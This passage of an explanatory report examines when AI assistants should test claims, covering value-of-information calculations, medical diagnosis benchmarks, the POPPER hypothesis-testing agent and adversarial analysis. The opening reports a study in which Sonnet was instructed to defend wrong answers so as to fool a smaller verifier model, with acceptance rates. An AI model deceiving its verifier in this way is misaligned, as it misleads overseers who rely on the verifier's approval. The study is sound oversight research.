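| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 2.0 |

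Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 6.1% of these defenses. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep its defense convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

Both figures are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's own wrong answers that Haiku accepted. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet's mistakes came from questions it found hard, while the deliberate lies covered all 198 questions. Still, like the database study, it suggests that overseers shouldn't use planted falsehoods alone to estimate how many real mistakes a verifier will miss. The test also covered only two sets of instructions, and a model trained to get past Haiku might find a better strategy.

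On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted Sonnet's wrong answers slightly more often than its right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered. An overseer with the same gaps could read the whole exchange without noticing the problem. To find out how reliable Haiku's approval was, the overseer would need questions on the same subject whose answers were already known.

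## When should an assistant run the test itself, or simply answer?

Even a test that rarely passes a false claim can waste the user's time. If a developer would fix the database query whatever the test showed, running the test only delays the repair. An assistant therefore has to decide whether a question needs a test and, if it has access to the developer's system, whether to run the test itself.

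### What a test is worth

The value of information is the most that someone should pay to see a piece of evidence before making a decision:

value = expected loss if you decide now − expected loss if you decide after the test

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision and its value is greater than its cost.

In the slow-page example with two suspected causes, the probability is 60% for the query and 40% for the images. Suppose fixing the wrong one wastes 240 minutes. A developer who decides now will fix the query and has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 96 minutes.

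Suppose the developer first switches the query off, then fixes the query if the page becomes fast and the images if it stays slow. This leads to the wrong fix if the images are the cause but the page speeds up anyway (0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04), or if the query is the cause but the page stays slow (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03). The expected loss falls to 0.07 × 240, or about 17 minutes, so the one-minute test is worth up to 79 minutes.

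The table repeats the calculation for other tests and starting probabilities.

| Test | Query's probability beforehand | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the query | 0.60 | 96 min | 16.8 min | 79.2 min |
| Searching the log for slow queries | 0.60 | 96 min | 81.6 min | 14.4 min |
| Searching the log for the timeout message | 0.60 | 96 min | 96 min | 0 |
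| Switching off the query | 0.90 | 24 min | 13.2 min | 10.8 min |
| Switching off the query | 0.99 | 2.4 min | 2.4 min | 0 |

Finding the timeout message would prove that the query is to blame, but the developer was going to fix the query anyway. Not finding it would lower the probability that the query is to blame only to 0.59, which doesn't change the decision either. Similarly, if the developer is already 99% sure, a slow page would lower the probability to 0.85, and fixing the query would still be the better choice. Neither test is worth running, even though both have a positive expected information gain.

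Once an assistant is more than about 95% sure that the query is the cause, switching it off as a test is no longer useful. The assistant should just name the cause, provided its confidence is justified. If it claims to be 99% sure but is right only 80% of the time, skipping the test loses the developer about 34 minutes on average. This is a real risk, since Igoe and colleagues found that models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

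The time lost to a wrong fix matters just as much. At a starting probability of 0.6, the test saves on average about a third of the time a wrong fix would waste, so a one-minute test is worth running only if a wrong fix would waste more than three minutes. If both fixes are quick to apply and easy to undo, the developer should skip the test and try the likelier one.

When several tests are available, their order matters too. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) gives a rule for the simple case in which each possible cause has its own conclusive test: start with the cause that has the highest probability divided by testing time. Suppose testing the query (probability 0.48) takes ten minutes, testing the images (0.32) takes two, and testing the drawing (0.20) takes five. The developer should test the images first, then the query. Finding the cause takes 9.8 minutes on average in this order, compared with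 12.0 when starting with the most likely cause.

### Diagnosis when every test has a price

Doctors make the same calculation with more at stake, and researchers have built simulations in which a model pays for each medical test it orders. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. A model or a doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model has the case file and reveals only the information requested. Prices come mainly from a large US health system's published price list.

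| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| General doctors (21) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the panel versions, o3 played five doctors. One tracked how likely each diagnosis was, another chose tests that would distinguish between the leading diagnoses, and a third looked for evidence against the most likely one. A fourth objected to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checked the panel's work for errors. Without these roles, o3 tended to order tests that seemed reasonable rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar.

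In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitizer, then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and spent $795.

The doctors' score is a poor guide to ordinary practice because they were generalists, could not look anything up, and saw only the 56 most recent cases. The models are also old now. But the comparison between versions of o3 shows that a model can spend much less on tests without becoming less accurate.

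It also shows how expensive the last few correct answers can be. Combining several panels instead of using one panel with a budget raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and costs an extra $4,788 a case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying if the diagnosis leads to a cure, but the patient gains little if the treatment would have been the same.

In *CDPR*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that gave credit for a correct diagnosis and subtracted an amount for each test, for the test's price, and for any request for an unavailable test. Because the diagnosis comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which tests helped. When the model was uncertain about the next step, they therefore tried the alternatives, simulated a few steps ahead, and rewarded the chosen step for doing better than the average alternative.

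On 750 hospital cases, the trained model was right 53.1% of the time and spent $36.65 per case. The same model trained only on whether its final diagnosis was correct scored 47.3% and spent $52.30. Removing the price from the reward barely affected accuracy (52.1%), but spending more than doubled to $79.20. A version that was given every test result at once did no better, at 50.2%, and its tests cost $395.40.

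On a harder set of cases from another hospital, the trained model scored 30.1%, while a larger model that ordered more tests scored 34.2% at about 16 times the cost.

In both studies the model orders the tests and makes the diagnosis, so neither study compares users who receive a test with users who receive a verdict. The tests were simulated and could not hurt anyone. Nori and colleagues note that their prices don't fully capture risk, discomfort or delay, and that they could not measure false alarms because none of their patients was healthy.

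### Why hand over a test the agent could run?

A coding agent can often switch off the query, time the page and report the result. This answers the main objection to proposed tests, that they make work for the user. It also makes more tests worth running, because a test that saves the developer two minutes is worthwhile if reading the result takes only ten seconds.

The agent can't always run the test itself. For example, it can't examine a patient or ask the sales team what changed last week. The user may also know something the agent doesn't about the consequences of running the test, such as that a sale starts in five minutes. And if developers run the test themselves, they don't have to trust the agent's report of the result.

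A sensible policy would have the agent run tests that are harmless, easy to undo and within its existing permissions, preferably on a copy of the system. It would state its prediction first and include the exact steps so that the developer can repeat the test. It would hand over tests that affect other people and any test whose result an overseer needs to rely on. This is an untested suggestion.

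### POPPER, an agent that tests hypotheses

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent that runs its own tests and limits how often it accepts a false hypothesis. They named it POPPER, after the philosopher. A typical hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signaling protein in the immune system. POPPER works in four steps:

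1. A design agent states something that should be true if the gene has *no* such role, and proposes a test of it. The agent sees the names of the available data tables and columns but not the data, so it can't pick a test because it already knows the result.
2. Another model discards the test if the statement doesn't follow closely enough.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, which produces a *p*-value.
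4. A program converts the *p*-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. POPPER accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which should limit false acceptances to 10%. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a maximum of three or five.

The conversion formula is e = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. The published figures for ZAP70 match κ = ½, which gives e = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

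| Test | *p*-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | About 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity rise and fall with that of related genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | About 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

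The first and third *p*-values follow from the running products. Those two tests found nothing and each halved the product, but the fourth raised it well above 10.

POPPER tries to refute the claim that the gene has no such role, rather than the scientist's hypothesis that it does. If it fails, the hypothesis remains unproven, but POPPER never concludes that it is false.

Huang and colleagues measured false acceptances by shuffling the data so that any real relationship disappeared. The table gives the range across three sets of hypotheses, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model.

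| Method | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining *p*-values | 17–31% | 65–80% |
| A general-purpose coding agent | 0–8% | 1–38% |

The safeguards depend on a capable model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. In an analysis of 128 failures, the most common causes were misread *p*-values (36%) and ineffective tests (28%).

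Nine computational biologists who had doctorates or were studying for them tested hypotheses from one of the sets. POPPER had similar error rates and worked 9.7 times as fast, although nine people are too few to reveal modest differences.

POPPER is 6 to 7 times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one, so its acceptance is useful but not conclusive evidence. Huang and colleagues warn that if most of the hypotheses tested are false, many of the accepted ones will be too. On the broadest of the three sets, POPPER accepted 63.8% of true hypotheses and 10.3% of false ones. At those rates, if only one in ten hypotheses were true, 59% of the accepted ones would be false. An agent that generates and tests hundreds of unlikely hypotheses could therefore still mislead its user.

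### Choosing new experiments

POPPER searched existing data, but some questions need a new measurement. Suppose a drug slows an enzyme. It may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach to another part of the enzyme. Both explanations can fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when a scientist adds a large amount of that molecule.

The system that Yuh and colleagues published in October 2026 looks for experiments like this by calculating expected information gain. They also tested whether a language model should interpret the results itself. Claude Opus 5.5 received 20 measurements and 12 candidate equations, one of them correct. When it chose an equation and estimated the numbers in it, its prediction error was 39% lower than when it predicted new results directly. When a program did both jobs, the error was 79% lower. The program picked the right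 equation 85% of the time, compared with 79% for Claude.

In this comparison, an explicit calculation did better than a model's impression of the data. However, all the experiments were simulated, and the correct equation was always on the list. An agent that runs its own tests should probably let a program do the arithmetic where it can.

An agent also needs to know when to stop testing. When progress stalls, the program described by Shetty and Braga-Neto gives one of three answers: the data are sufficient and the agent should keep thinking, a better experiment of the same kind would help, or no experiment of that kind would help, so even an easy one isn't worth running. They checked 62 standard systems of equations. In 60, the planned data were enough to determine the unknown numbers. One needed an extra starting condition, and in the other no permitted experiment would have worked.

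### Should every result come with an attempt to refute it?

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents that only analyze data can make science less reliable. Each time an agent reanalyzes the same medical data with a different method, it can produce another plausible explanation without ruling out the earlier ones. Repeated attempts at writing a program do narrow the possibilities, because running a faulty program exposes the fault.

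Two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each 10 units of vitamin D (*p* = 0.0006). The second found almost no difference (*p* = 0.855).

The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the same 10 units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found. But someone who read only one report would still reach a different conclusion from someone who read only the other.

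Fa and Culjak want agents to search for ways a claim could fail and to present every result with the best attempt to refute it. Scientists could once justify skipping this work because serious checks took time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can check it just as easily. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals require a runnable copy of each analysis and encourage reviewers to use an agent that tries to refute its main claim.

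They praise POPPER as a step in this direction but object that it only analyzes existing databases. Statistical checks can't replace an experiment that changes something and observes the effect. They expect the problem to shrink as agents gain control of automated laboratories.

One weakness of their proposal, which they don't address, is that the agent that wrote the analysis may also choose checks that its analysis will pass. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that agents can now calculate a *p*-value automatically but have no comparable way to decide whether the test was appropriate or large enough.

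### More ideas than anyone can test

Limited laboratory time also makes it hard to require a test for every claim. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI is moving the bottleneck in research to later stages, such as experiments and checking. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall adds that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

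Nobody knows how many of the untested hypotheses are worth testing. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview by Gamble (2026), Codreanu says the study did not assess their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. He also suggests AI could help score them on criteria such as feasibility, novelty and expected value.

When experiments have to queue, each one delays everything behind it. A laboratory with time for only ten experiments should turn down an eleventh, even if it would have been worth running on its own. An assistant that adds a plausible experiment to every answer would make the backlog worse. A more useful assistant would estimate what each result could change and recommend dropping the experiments that could change nothing.

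### When a plain answer is better

A test can be worth running even in an emergency. If a website is down until the developer finds the right fix, a one-minute test that saves an average of 79 minutes is more valuable than usual. Acting first makes sense when waiting does lasting harm and the action is fairly safe.

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of a dangerous infection and the test takes an hour. If the patient is infected, waiting adds two percentage points to the risk of serious harm. If not, treatment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. With these invented figures, waiting adds an average risk of 1.6%, and treating at once adds 0.02%. The assistant should recommend treatment now, and the doctor can still take a sample for the test.

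Some tests are dangerous. A company could find out whether its backup works by deleting the original files, but it should restore the backup to a spare computer instead. The risk of damage should count against a test. If switching off the query had a 1% chance of causing a fault that took a week to repair, the expected repair time would be about 101 minutes, more than the 79 minutes the test is worth. An agent that can act on a live system should be especially careful, because it may run such a test before anyone has weighed the risk.

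Questions of value often have no falsification test. Suppose a shop owner asks whether to remove large photographs from a page to make it faster. A test can show how many seconds this saves, and perhaps how it affects sales, but not how much the owner should care about a beautiful page. The assistant can give an opinion with its reasons, or ask what matters most to the owner, but it shouldn't present a measurement of speed as the whole answer.

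Finally, an existing check may already settle a claim. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Before then, mathematicians could test the hypothesis by calculating more of the points it describes, since a single point in the wrong place would have refuted it. If a user asks today whether the hypothesis is true, the assistant should say yes and point to the proof.

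Few claims outside mathematics can be settled this way. As Hall notes, formal rules are enough to check a proof, but a scientist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Even a checked proof establishes only the exact statement the computer checked. If an assistant proves that a program sorts names correctly, the user may still find that, under the proof's definition of "correctly", every capital letter comes before every lowercase one. A ten-second test on the user's own list is therefore still worth proposing.
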